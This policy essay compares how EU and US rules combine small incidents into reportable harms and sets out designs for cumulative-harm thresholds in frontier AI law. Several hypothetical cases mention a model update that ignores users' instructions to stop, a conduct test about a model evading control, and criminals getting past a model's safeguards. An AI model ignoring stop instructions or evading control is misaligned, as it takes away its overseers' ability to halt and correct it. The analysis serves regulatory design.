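The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU to report major technology incidents since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". An incident must affect a critical service and usually meet at least two of six thresholds, although a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss is enough by itself. The thresholds include:

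- more than 100,000 affected clients, or more than 10% of those who use the service
- more than two hours of downtime in a critical service, or an incident longer than 24 hours
- more than €100,000 in costs and losses to the firm
- an effect in at least two EU countries
- damage to the firm's reputation, for instance through press coverage or repeated complaints from different clients

Under Article 8(2) of the regulation, a firm must treat incidents that individually fall short of this test as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together pass the test. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest are exempt.

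Suppose 2 million people use a bank's payment app, and the same software fault crashes it in January, March and May. Each crash locks out a different 45,000 customers for 50 minutes and costs the bank €30,000.

| | Each crash | All three | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 45,000 | 135,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Downtime | 50 minutes | 150 minutes | More than 120 minutes |
| Cost | €30,000 | €90,000 | More than €100,000 |

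No single crash meets any of these thresholds. After the March crash, the totals of 90,000 clients and 100 minutes are still too low. The May crash takes both totals above their thresholds, so the bank has to report one major incident, even though the total cost remains below €100,000.

If the same 45,000 customers were locked out each time, the bank could argue that only 45,000 customers were affected. It would then meet only the downtime threshold and would not have to report the crashes. The regulation doesn't specify whether to count a customer once or once per crash.

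A bank could also dispute that incidents share a cause. If it blamed a database error in January and a network error in March, it could avoid counting the two together, even if neglected maintenance caused both. Courts have the same difficulty with the cause test in insurance. The word "apparent" helps a little, because the bank can't wait for a finished investigation before comparing incidents.

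The Commission justifies the rule by saying that recurring incidents can reveal "significant deficiencies and weaknesses" in how a firm manages risk. Three short crashes at a bank may do little harm, but they suggest that the bank didn't fix the fault after the first.

A bank must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice and a final one within a month of the fuller report. For recurring incidents, it provides the information in aggregated form, under an implementing regulation that Glama reproduces.

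The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the best evidence on how the system performs, counts 3,383 major incidents in DORA's first year, or 0.18 per firm. The total doesn't show how often firms combined smaller incidents to reach the threshold, and it leaves out the roughly 15% of notified incidents whose final reports had not arrived by the cutoff date.

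The authorities found that reporting practices still differ between countries and sectors. One firm applied the criteria in its own way for much of the year, which inflated the figure for its whole sector. Banks reported an average of 0.57 incidents each and payment firms 0.23. The authorities think these two sectors account for most reports partly because they have had a similar duty since 2018. If so, firms new to reporting may be missing some incidents, and a rule that requires them to look for patterns every month is probably harder to follow than one about a single large outage.

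DORA adds up one firm's incidents over time but not the effects of one fault across several firms. If a shared supplier's fault locked out 45,000 customers at each of three banks for 50 minutes, those figures alone wouldn't require any of the banks to report it, because the European Supervisory Authorities expect a report only from firms for which the event is major. This gap matters because almost a third of the major incidents in 2025 began with suppliers and other third parties.

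A related EU regulation for cloud providers and other digital businesses has a narrower version of the rule. According to Springlex's *Recurring incidents* (2024), the regulation uses the same six-month period and also requires a common cause, but adds together only financial losses. Repeated failures that harmed customers but cost the company little would not count.

### A series of related cyberattacks

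Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 require public companies to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. An incident can be a single unauthorised occurrence or "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", according to eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*. CustomsMobile's *§ 229.106* had the same wording in July 2026.

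An intruder who copied 20,000 customer records a month might not do material damage in any one month, but the loss of 240,000 records over a year could well be material. BDO's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* explains that the SEC included a series in the definition because cyberattacks can compound over time.

The SEC originally proposed a broader rule that would have required companies to disclose previously undisclosed incidents once they became material in the aggregate, whether or not they were related. Companies objected that this would be hard to apply, and the SEC narrowed the rule to a series of related occurrences. California's drafters faced a similar objection to "scheme, or course of conduct" in SB 53, but they deleted the phrase without replacing it.

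The SEC didn't define "related" or set a time limit. When it adopted the rule, it gave two examples: one attacker who makes many small attacks on the same company, and several attackers who exploit the same weakness in that company. The second example is broad because the attackers need not know each other. This example differs from the insurance cases in which courts looked for a common plan.

The attacks can form an incident without doing damage. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* points out that the definition depends on whether they "jeopardize" a company's systems or data. But the company has to disclose the incident only if it is material.

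The company itself decides whether attacks are related and material, and it may expect its share price to fall if it decides they are. An article on JD Supra lists ways a company might delay the decision, such as extending its internal deadlines for assessing an incident's severity. A company that wrongly treats ten attacks as unrelated files nothing, so public filings can't show how often this happens.

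### Losses within one year

The main American law against hacking adds together losses that occur within a year. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, someone who breaks into a computer and recklessly damages it normally faces up to a year in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to five years if the offence causes one of six kinds of harm, including a loss of at least $5,000 to one or more people "during any 1-year period". If the damage was intentional, the same harms raise the maximum to ten years.

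If a hacker damages 200 home computers and each owner spends $40 on repairs, the $8,000 total exceeds the threshold. "Loss" includes the cost of investigating the attack and restoring data, as well as revenue lost while a service was interrupted. SB 53's $1 billion threshold may not include these kinds of costs.

The statute also allows the higher sentence when someone damages ten or more computers within a year, however small the loss. Prosecutors can prove this more easily because they don't need repair bills from every owner.

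In a case brought by the federal government, losses from "a related course of conduct" that affected other computers can count toward the $5,000. Congress added this clause in 2001. Victims can also sue if they meet the $5,000 threshold, but they can't rely on this clause or the ten-computer rule.

Courts have disagreed about whether private plaintiffs' losses must come from a single act. In 2001 a federal judge in New York ruled on a suit against the advertising company DoubleClick over cookies it had placed on many people's computers. The judge held that the plaintiffs could add losses across victims and over time only if one act had caused them. In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), a company argued that no single intrusion it made into a competitor's website had caused $5,000 of damage. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because the statute set only a time limit and did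 not require a single act.

A similar dispute arose over theft from organisations that receive federal money, which is a federal crime if the property is worth at least $5,000. According to the Department of Justice's *1013. Aggregation*, an archived manual for prosecutors, neither the statute nor its history indicates whether smaller thefts can be combined to reach that threshold. Courts allowed this when the thefts were part of a single scheme, and the Sixth Circuit also required them to fall within the same year.

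Prosecutors still use the $5,000 threshold for hacking. In an appeal reproduced by FindLaw, two men accused of wire fraud also faced two charges that included it. But the statute doesn't require anyone to watch for small losses and add them up. Investigators or victims have to do that afterwards, and a person who has lost $40 has little reason to report it.

### Three lawsuits over one product

Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when three suits over a particular model of its product end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a set two-year period, according to the commission's *16 C.F.R. Part 1116* (1992). Each suit must allege death or grievous bodily injury, such as an amputation, permanent brain damage or an injury that requires 30 consecutive days in hospital. The regulations were still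 in the federal code in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Part 1116*.

Under section 37, several lawsuits that arise from one incident count as one. If ten families sued over the same exploding heater, the manufacturer would not have to report under that section, but three suits over three separate heaters would require a report. This is the reverse of SB 53's single-incident condition. Injuries in three separate incidents are better evidence of a problem with the product than injuries in one, even if fewer people are hurt.

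The suits only need to involve the same model. The Consumer Product Safety Commission explains that the type of injury and the alleged cause can differ from case to case. For example, one plaintiff might blame a heater's wiring while another blames its missing warning label.

The commission calls section 37 a "safety net" for hazards that manufacturers have failed to report, deliberately or by accident. Section 15(b) of the same act requires them to report much earlier, once they have reasonable grounds to think that a product puts people at undue risk of death or serious injury. Unlike that duty, section 37 mostly doesn't depend on the manufacturer's judgement, because the manufacturer has to report within 30 days of the third case even if it believes that its product injured nobody. It can deny responsibility in the report, doesn't have to disclose what it paid, and admits no liability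 by reporting.

The rule's simplicity has several costs:

- **Fixed periods.** Each period starts on 1 January of an odd-numbered year. If a manufacturer settles suits in November 2026, December 2026 and January 2027, it has two in one period and one in the next, and doesn't have to report. If it settles them in January 2025, December 2025 and December 2026, it does.
- **Delay.** A lawsuit can take years to end, and people may go on buying the product in the meantime.
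- **Settlements before a lawsuit.** Only suits filed in court count, so a manufacturer that pays victims before they sue can avoid reaching three.
- **The definition of a model.** The manufacturer decides whether two versions of a product are different enough to be separate models. A company that often changes its designs may be able to spread the same number of lawsuits across several models.

The commission also made an exception for asbestos, which causes slow, widespread harm. Manufacturers have to report only suits over products that consumers bought for personal use. The commission said it might grant similar relief for other products with a risk of chronic injury if manufacturers showed that reporting would be unduly burdensome and unlikely to produce useful information. A count of three lawsuits is a useful signal when suits are rare, but much less informative when a product has already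 led to thousands.

### A rise in the rate of minor injuries

In the EU, manufacturers of medical devices have to report serious incidents individually. Article 88 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) also requires them to report a "statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents, such as a rash under an adhesive patch, or of expected side effects. This requirement applies if the increase could significantly change the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and the resulting risks are or may become unacceptable.

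The manufacturer decides in advance how often it expects each problem, how long it will observe, and which statistical method it will use. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), draft guidance from a group of national representatives, advises manufacturers to include events worldwide and then notify the authorities in each participating country where the events occurred.

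Suppose a manufacturer expects 20 rashes for every 10,000 people who use its patch over six months, and has decided that more than 25 would be unacceptable. With 50,000 users, it expects 100 rashes but receives 130 reports.

If rashes occur independently at the expected rate, the standard deviation of the total is about 10 (the square root of 100), so 130 reports is three standard deviations above the expected number. The probability of at least that many by chance is about 0.2%. The new rate of 26 per 10,000 is also above the acceptable limit. The manufacturer has to report the trend, although no patient suffered anything worse than a rash.

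This method works best for products that a great many people use. With only 5,000 users, the manufacturer would expect 10 rashes, and 13 reports would be the same 30% increase. But the probability of at least 13 by chance is about 21%, so the increase would not be statistically significant.

The manufacturer's choice of baseline matters just as much. If it had expected 30 rashes per 10,000 users, it would have predicted 150, and 130 would have looked like an improvement. A high but steady rate doesn't trigger a report either, because nothing has increased. Under the draft guidance, the manufacturer should analyse any new kind of problem and add it to the device's documents. The problem then counts as expected, and the manufacturer watches for a further increase.

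Under-reporting does less damage here than to a rule based on a total. If only one patient in ten reports a rash, the manufacturer will greatly undercount rashes, but it can still detect a large increase as long as that proportion stays the same. A change in the proportion is a more serious problem. A newspaper article about the patch could lead more patients to report rashes, so that harm appears to rise when the patch is no more harmful than before.

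A manufacturer that finds a trend must investigate the cause and reduce the risk, for example by changing the design, the instructions or the packaging. The authorities can assess the trend themselves and require further measures. They must then inform the Commission, the other national authorities and the body that certified the device, as Advisera's *Trend reporting* sets out.

The practice still seems unsettled. Article 88 took effect in May 2021, but the guidance on what counts as a significant increase was still a draft in September 2025, according to Casus Consulting (2025). In December 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the condition about unacceptable risks, a change that would require manufacturers to report some trends earlier. The Council of the EU (2026) was still examining the proposal in June, and the European Parliament hopes to vote on its position in early 2027.

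### The information each rule needs

All five rules depend on someone recording the small events. Under four of them, the company whose product or systems are involved is mainly responsible for this, and it also has considerable influence over whether the events are treated as related. The hacking statute leaves both tasks to investigators and victims, who have more reason to find a link but much less access to the records.

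| Technique | What is counted | Period | What links the events | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring incidents (DORA) | Clients, downtime, costs and other effects | Six months | Same apparent root cause, at one firm | A log of minor incidents, with the cause and effects of each |
| Related events (SEC) | Effects that matter to investors | No limit | "Related", which the rule doesn't define | Records of past intrusions, and evidence of a common attacker or weakness |
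| Sum over a period (hacking statute) | Money lost, or computers damaged | One year | The same offence; in government cases, also a related course of conduct | Dates and costs for each victim, and evidence of who was responsible |
| Count of cases (section 37) | Lawsuits settled or won by plaintiffs | Fixed two-year periods | Same product model | A list of lawsuits by model, alleged injury and date of outcome |
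| Change in rate (Article 88) | Minor incidents and expected side effects | Chosen by the manufacturer | Same or similar type of event, in the same device or group of devices | An expected rate, the number of users, and reports collected in a consistent way |

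## How a cumulative threshold for frontier AI could be drafted

In July 2026, two American proposals took opposite approaches to cumulative harm. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill published by Representative Lori Trahan's office, keeps California's figures and its single-incident condition. It also adds a comma before "arising from a single incident", which makes it clearer that the condition applies to deaths as well as property damage.

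The other proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Under the bill, 100 deaths would count as catastrophic whether they came from one event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over 12 months. The earlier example of bad medical advice, with 100 scattered deaths in a year, would just reach that figure.

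Anyone drafting a cumulative threshold has to make at least six choices:

| Choice | Main options | Future of Life Institute's model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | Deaths, injuries, money, or a named kind of harm with no number | 100 deaths, 500 substantial physical injuries or illnesses, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Period | A year, several years or no limit | Any 12 months |
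| Link between events | Same actor, method, defect, model or developer | Same developer, for deaths and injuries |
| Baseline | None, a world without the model, or an earlier model | None |
| Trigger | A forecast of harm, or harm that has happened | Harm that has happened |
| Consequence | Assess, report, reduce the risk or pay compensation | Strict liability |

The legal consequence of crossing the threshold affects how much proof the other drafting choices require. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. But a family suing over one death from bad medical advice would apparently still have to show that the same developer's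 models had caused at least 99 other deaths within 12 months. American courts already struggle with small, scattered injuries. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of federal court opinions, notes that the diffuse harms of algorithmic discrimination are hard to combine in a class action. A threshold that triggered a duty to assess risk, rather than liability, could rest on much weaker evidence.

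Four possible designs follow, each with illustrative wording. Three cases test them:

- About 3,000 criminals who have never met use one model to write scam messages, and direct it throughout. In a year they steal $2 billion, which is $1.2 billion more than they would have stolen without it.
- A faulty update to a model that operates medical equipment leads to 70 serious injuries in separate homes over three weeks, as in the earlier example.
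- A foreign agency uses a model to write posts for thousands of fake accounts before an election. The posts change some votes, but nobody is hurt and no property is lost.

### Adding schemes or related incidents

The smallest change would restore the phrase that California's drafters cut in 2025. Illustrative wording:

> ... arising from a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a frontier model doing any of the following ...

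This would help with the faulty update. Suzukawa held that three decades of making asbestos products were a course of conduct, and three weeks of a model ignoring instructions to stop fits that term at least as well. The injuries would still have to meet the conduct test, which they do only if ignoring a user counts as evading control.

The restored phrase would not cover the fraud, because 3,000 unconnected people each ran a separate scheme. The conduct test would also exclude it, since people directed the model. The influence campaign is plainly one scheme, but a changed vote is neither an injury nor a loss of property.

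A drafter could instead define the link between events. Illustrative wording:

> "Incident" includes a series of related incidents within any 12-month period. Incidents are related if they involve the same frontier model and result from the same actor, defect or failed safeguard.

The injuries from the faulty update are clearly related under this wording. The frauds are related only if the criminals all got past the same safeguard, for instance by copying a trick from an online forum. They are not related if the criminals just used the model's ordinary ability to write, because no safeguard failed.

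*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking incidents more broadly, by grouping those that share a root cause. The cause could be technical, contextual or a capability of the model, and each type of cause would have its own time window. The researchers tried their criteria on ten cases. In one, thousands of users, acting without coordination, used xAI's Grok to make non-consensual sexual images, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Grouping the images led the researchers to escalate the case, though no single image would have justified doing so.

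If a capability can be the shared cause, the frauds are related, because the model's skill at writing scams contributed to all of them. But by that reasoning, almost every other misuse of the model is related too. A drafter who accepts so broad a link has effectively set a threshold for each model's total harm, and it would be clearer to do so explicitly. The conduct test would also have to change before the fraud could count.

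### A yearly total of excess harm

The third design drops both the link and the list of conduct. Illustrative wording:

> A large frontier developer shall assess whether any of its frontier models is likely, in any 12-month period, to cause excess harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses. "Excess harm" means harm beyond what would have occurred without the model.

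The fraud would count, because the model added $1.2 billion to the losses. The faulty update would also count, unless at least 20 of the 70 people would have been injured anyway. The influence campaign still would not count, because the unit of harm is the same.

The difficulty is measurement. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

**Excess harm = N × (r₁ − r₀) × h**

N is the number of exposures, such as users of the model or conversations on a topic. r₁ is the harm rate with the model, r₀ is the rate without it, and h is the harm per case.

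Suppose 10 million people a year ask a model about their medicines. Researchers follow 1 million of them and 1 million people who don't use the model. They find 120 serious injuries from wrong doses among the users and 100 among the others. Each case is one injury, so h is 1:

10,000,000 × (0.00012 − 0.00010) × 1 = 200 excess injuries

The estimate is four times the threshold of 50. But injuries this rare vary a good deal by chance, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −90 to 490. The data are consistent with the model causing hundreds of injuries or preventing some.

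The best estimate exceeds 50, but the lower end of the interval does not, so a statute has to specify which number to compare with the threshold. If the injury rates stayed the same, the researchers would need about 3.8 million people in each group before the whole interval was above 50. A sensible compromise would be to require further study when the best estimate exceeds the threshold, and to impose penalties only when the whole interval does.

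That interval reflects only chance. Confounding, in which something other than the model explains the difference between the groups, is a worse problem. People choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who ask about medicines may take more of them. If the users were already 20% more likely to be injured, the model would have caused none of the extra cases. If they were younger and healthier, and would otherwise have had 80 injuries per million, the true excess would be 400 cases.

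A harm that seems to result from using an AI system may also be what led the person to use it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may contribute to the isolation, the isolation may lead the person to the assistant, or both. They add that an average can hide harm to a group, but that badly designed searches for such groups produce unreliable findings.

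A randomised release, like the one suggested earlier for detecting political influence, would avoid self-selection. But it would usually compare the new model with the old one, not with no model.

Koessler and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models or those of its rivals. If every developer included its rivals' models, each could argue that its own model added almost nothing because criminals would switch to another chatbot, even though all the models together could add a great deal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers already use inconsistent baselines, including human performance. A statute could avoid this by defining the baseline as a fixed set of tools, such as those available to the public on a particular date.

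### Who would do the measuring

Developers have records of users' conversations, but hospitals, coroners and banks have the records of harm, so a developer rarely learns that a user has died, and a coroner may not know what the person asked a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues argue that this division of records justifies mandatory reporting, because developers see the early signs of most incidents and have the least incentive to report them. A public health agency could link the two sets of records, but many users would reasonably object to having their private conversations matched with their medical files.

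Some of the evidence is in neither set. Gomez and colleagues note that a group of influence campaigns by Russian military intelligence came to light through the work of intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors, not through developers' records. Evidence on fraud is also incomplete, because nobody counts failed attempts. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether harm from cyberattacks and deepfake scams was rising relative to exposure, but they found the data too poor to classify either.

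If penalties require the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold, developers may also prefer to commission small studies, because the intervals will be too wide to show that the threshold was crossed. The statute could set a minimum study size, or treat the upper end of the interval as the estimate until the developer produces a better one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check companies' estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking different people to estimate each one, so that no assessor could easily steer the result.

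The yearly assessment is a lot of work to demand for every model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Governor Newsom's expert group, says useful thresholds have to compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A drafter could require the assessment only for models with more than, say, 10 million monthly users, a figure companies can easily count.

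### Totals, rates and benefits

A threshold based on total deaths per year puts widely used models at a disadvantage. Suppose one model has 500 million users and causes one excess death a year for every 5 million of them, or 100 in total. Another has 2 million users and causes one for every 100,000, or 20 in total. Only the first exceeds a threshold of 50 deaths a year, although the second is 50 times as dangerous to each user. A threshold based on deaths per user, set between the two models' rates, would cover only the second, although the first causes more deaths.

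Totals and rates can also move in opposite directions in real data. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Failures grew by about two-thirds while the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. The failure estimates are probably too high, because the researchers applied OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones. The opposite trends are more credible because the same bias affects both years, but the researchers' model gives only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell.

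A high total is a good reason to study a harm, because many people are affected, while a high or rising rate is better evidence that something is wrong with the model. A law could use the total to trigger an assessment and the rate to decide what the developer has to fix. It would also need to specify which models to combine when calculating the total. If a developer offered five versions and each caused 40 deaths, none would exceed a threshold of 50 per model. The Future of Life Institute avoids this by combining all of one developer's models.

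A common harm could also exceed a yearly threshold every year. Gomez and colleagues call this a perpetual trigger, which forces officials either to respond every time, making the response meaningless, or to ignore a serious problem. They recommend that officials agree on standard categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and act on abnormal changes. That would work well for fraud once someone had set a reasonable baseline, but a high, steady rate of harm wouldn't trigger action, as under the EU's trend rule for medical devices.

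A threshold based on excess harm takes some account of a model's benefits, so the usual complaint that such thresholds ignore benefits is only partly right here. If a model's medical advice killed 100 people and saved 500, its excess deaths would be −400, well below the threshold. The institute's bill would count the 100 deaths, because it covers harm "caused by" a model and has no baseline. The net figure is more useful for deciding whether the model should be available, but it can hide a fault that the developer could correct without losing the benefits. Publishing both the net figure and the number of deaths caused would address this problem.

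Benefits of a different kind are harder to include, because there is no agreed way to subtract faster drug discovery from money lost to fraud. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit. They doubt this would work for AI, because company revenue may not reflect fundamental scientific advances.

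### Expected harm

A study of users takes too long to guide the initial decision to release a model, but that decision can be based on expected harm, a forecast that multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability. Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI risk thresholds could use the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars, for different dangers. A company would then be less likely to tolerate more risk from one capability than from another without noticing. They also advised stating increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

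Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the idea to hacking. For each type of attack, they calculate:

**Expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success**

Their baseline without AI includes 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords or take over accounts. One in ten succeeds and costs $10,000, so the expected harm is $80 billion a year. It also includes 60 attempts a year to disrupt critical infrastructure. One in ten succeeds and costs $3 billion, so the expected harm is $18 billion a year. A single-incident threshold of $1 billion would count only the infrastructure attacks, although the account thefts do more than four times as much damage. Expected harm multiplies cost by frequency, so it measures both in dollars per year.

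Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm AI adds by subtracting the expected harm without it from the expected harm with it. They estimate that a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of damage a year. About $49.7 billion of this would come from frequent, fairly unsophisticated attacks such as phishing and ransomware against small companies. They caution that a yearly total above $1 billion doesn't mean that any single incident would meet SB 53's threshold.

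The result depends heavily on who can use the model. The estimate is $135.8 billion if anyone can download it, $39.3 billion if the company adds safety filters to public access, and $320 million if only vetted customers can use it. To get below $1 billion, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9). An auditor could then check something specific, such as how often the company's vetting lets a criminal through.

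These estimates are much less certain than they look, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and fitted the baseline to an estimate of global cybercrime costs that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They stress that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across that range. But they also calculate that a model that never completed their simulated intrusion test would add $49.9 billion, so a $1 billion threshold would treat that weaker model the same as Mythos Preview.

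The estimates also do not account for defenders' use of AI. If defenders used it to cancel three-quarters of the added harm from the less sophisticated attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The estimates include no total for biological attacks because there is too little evidence.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to get better inputs, which is to ask experts how much a given test result should change each input and then run many simulations to get a range instead of a single figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies that method to hacking and expresses the risk as expected economic damage per year. Anterola and colleagues postponed the simulations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggests that such ranges could inform thresholds, though a statute would still have to specify which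 part of the range counts.

### Naming harms without a number

The fourth design avoids totals altogether. Illustrative wording:

> Before releasing a frontier model, and at least once a year afterwards, a large frontier developer shall assess and publish the model's effects on fraud, self-harm, severe mental illness and covert campaigns to influence elections, regardless of how much harm the developer expects.

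The closest existing example is the EU's Code of Practice, which lists four compulsory risks. A list can also include dangers that don't begin at a single moment. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) analyses gradual loss of control over AI separately from sudden loss of control.

This is the only one of the four designs that covers the influence campaign. It also covers the fraud, but it misses the faulty update because the list doesn't include malfunctions in medical equipment. The drafter could add them, but there will always be some harm that nobody thought to list. A yearly total doesn't require the developer to predict how people would be injured.

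| Case | Scheme or course of conduct | Series of related incidents | Yearly excess harm | Named harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by unconnected criminals | No | Only with a broad link and a wider conduct test | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty update | Probably | Yes, if it meets the conduct test | Yes | No, unless listed |
| Influence campaign | No | No | No | Yes |

In the United States, the duty to assess influence campaigns might not survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects most political speech, including many false statements. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online companies to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The court reasoned that the requirement forced companies to give opinions on controversial matters and pressed them to censor lawful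 material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks later, the same court ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

A duty to publish an assessment of a model's effect on elections looks similar. A drafter could reduce the First Amendment risk by limiting the duty to methods, such as fake identities and coordinated accounts, and excluding any assessment of whether the messages are true or harmful. The duty to assess fraud is much safer, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. *Visible to the Court* suggests that influence at scale may have no clear equivalent among the claims American courts hear, so a drafter has little other law on influence campaigns to borrow from.

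### Keeping the single-incident threshold as well

A wider definition could draw attention away from attacks that kill many people at once. Anterola and colleagues estimate that, of the $67.9 billion in harm that AI adds, about $10 million comes from critical infrastructure disruption and national-scale attacks. A company that divided its safety budget in proportion to expected harm would therefore spend almost all of it on more common attacks.

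Koessler and colleagues also think risk thresholds for developers may be especially justified when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible. Li and colleagues want harms that accumulate to get more attention, but they don't claim that these harms are as severe as existential threats.

Older industries deal with this by setting more than one limit. Many regulators have one threshold for the risk to an individual and another for events that kill several people. They can plot death tolls against how often such events happen, and require events with larger tolls to be much rarer. Insurers do something similar with money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) notes that policies covering AI have a limit for each claim and a much higher one for all claims together.

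A state could likewise keep its definition of catastrophic risk and create a separate term, such as "cumulative risk", with its own assessments and staff. This would protect the work on mass-casualty attacks better than broadening one definition to cover both kinds of risk. But SB 53's whistleblower protections and its ban on false statements depend on the existing term, so the drafter would have to extend both to the new term. The drafter could also lower the standard of proof for whistleblowers, which Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* considers too high for employees to meet.
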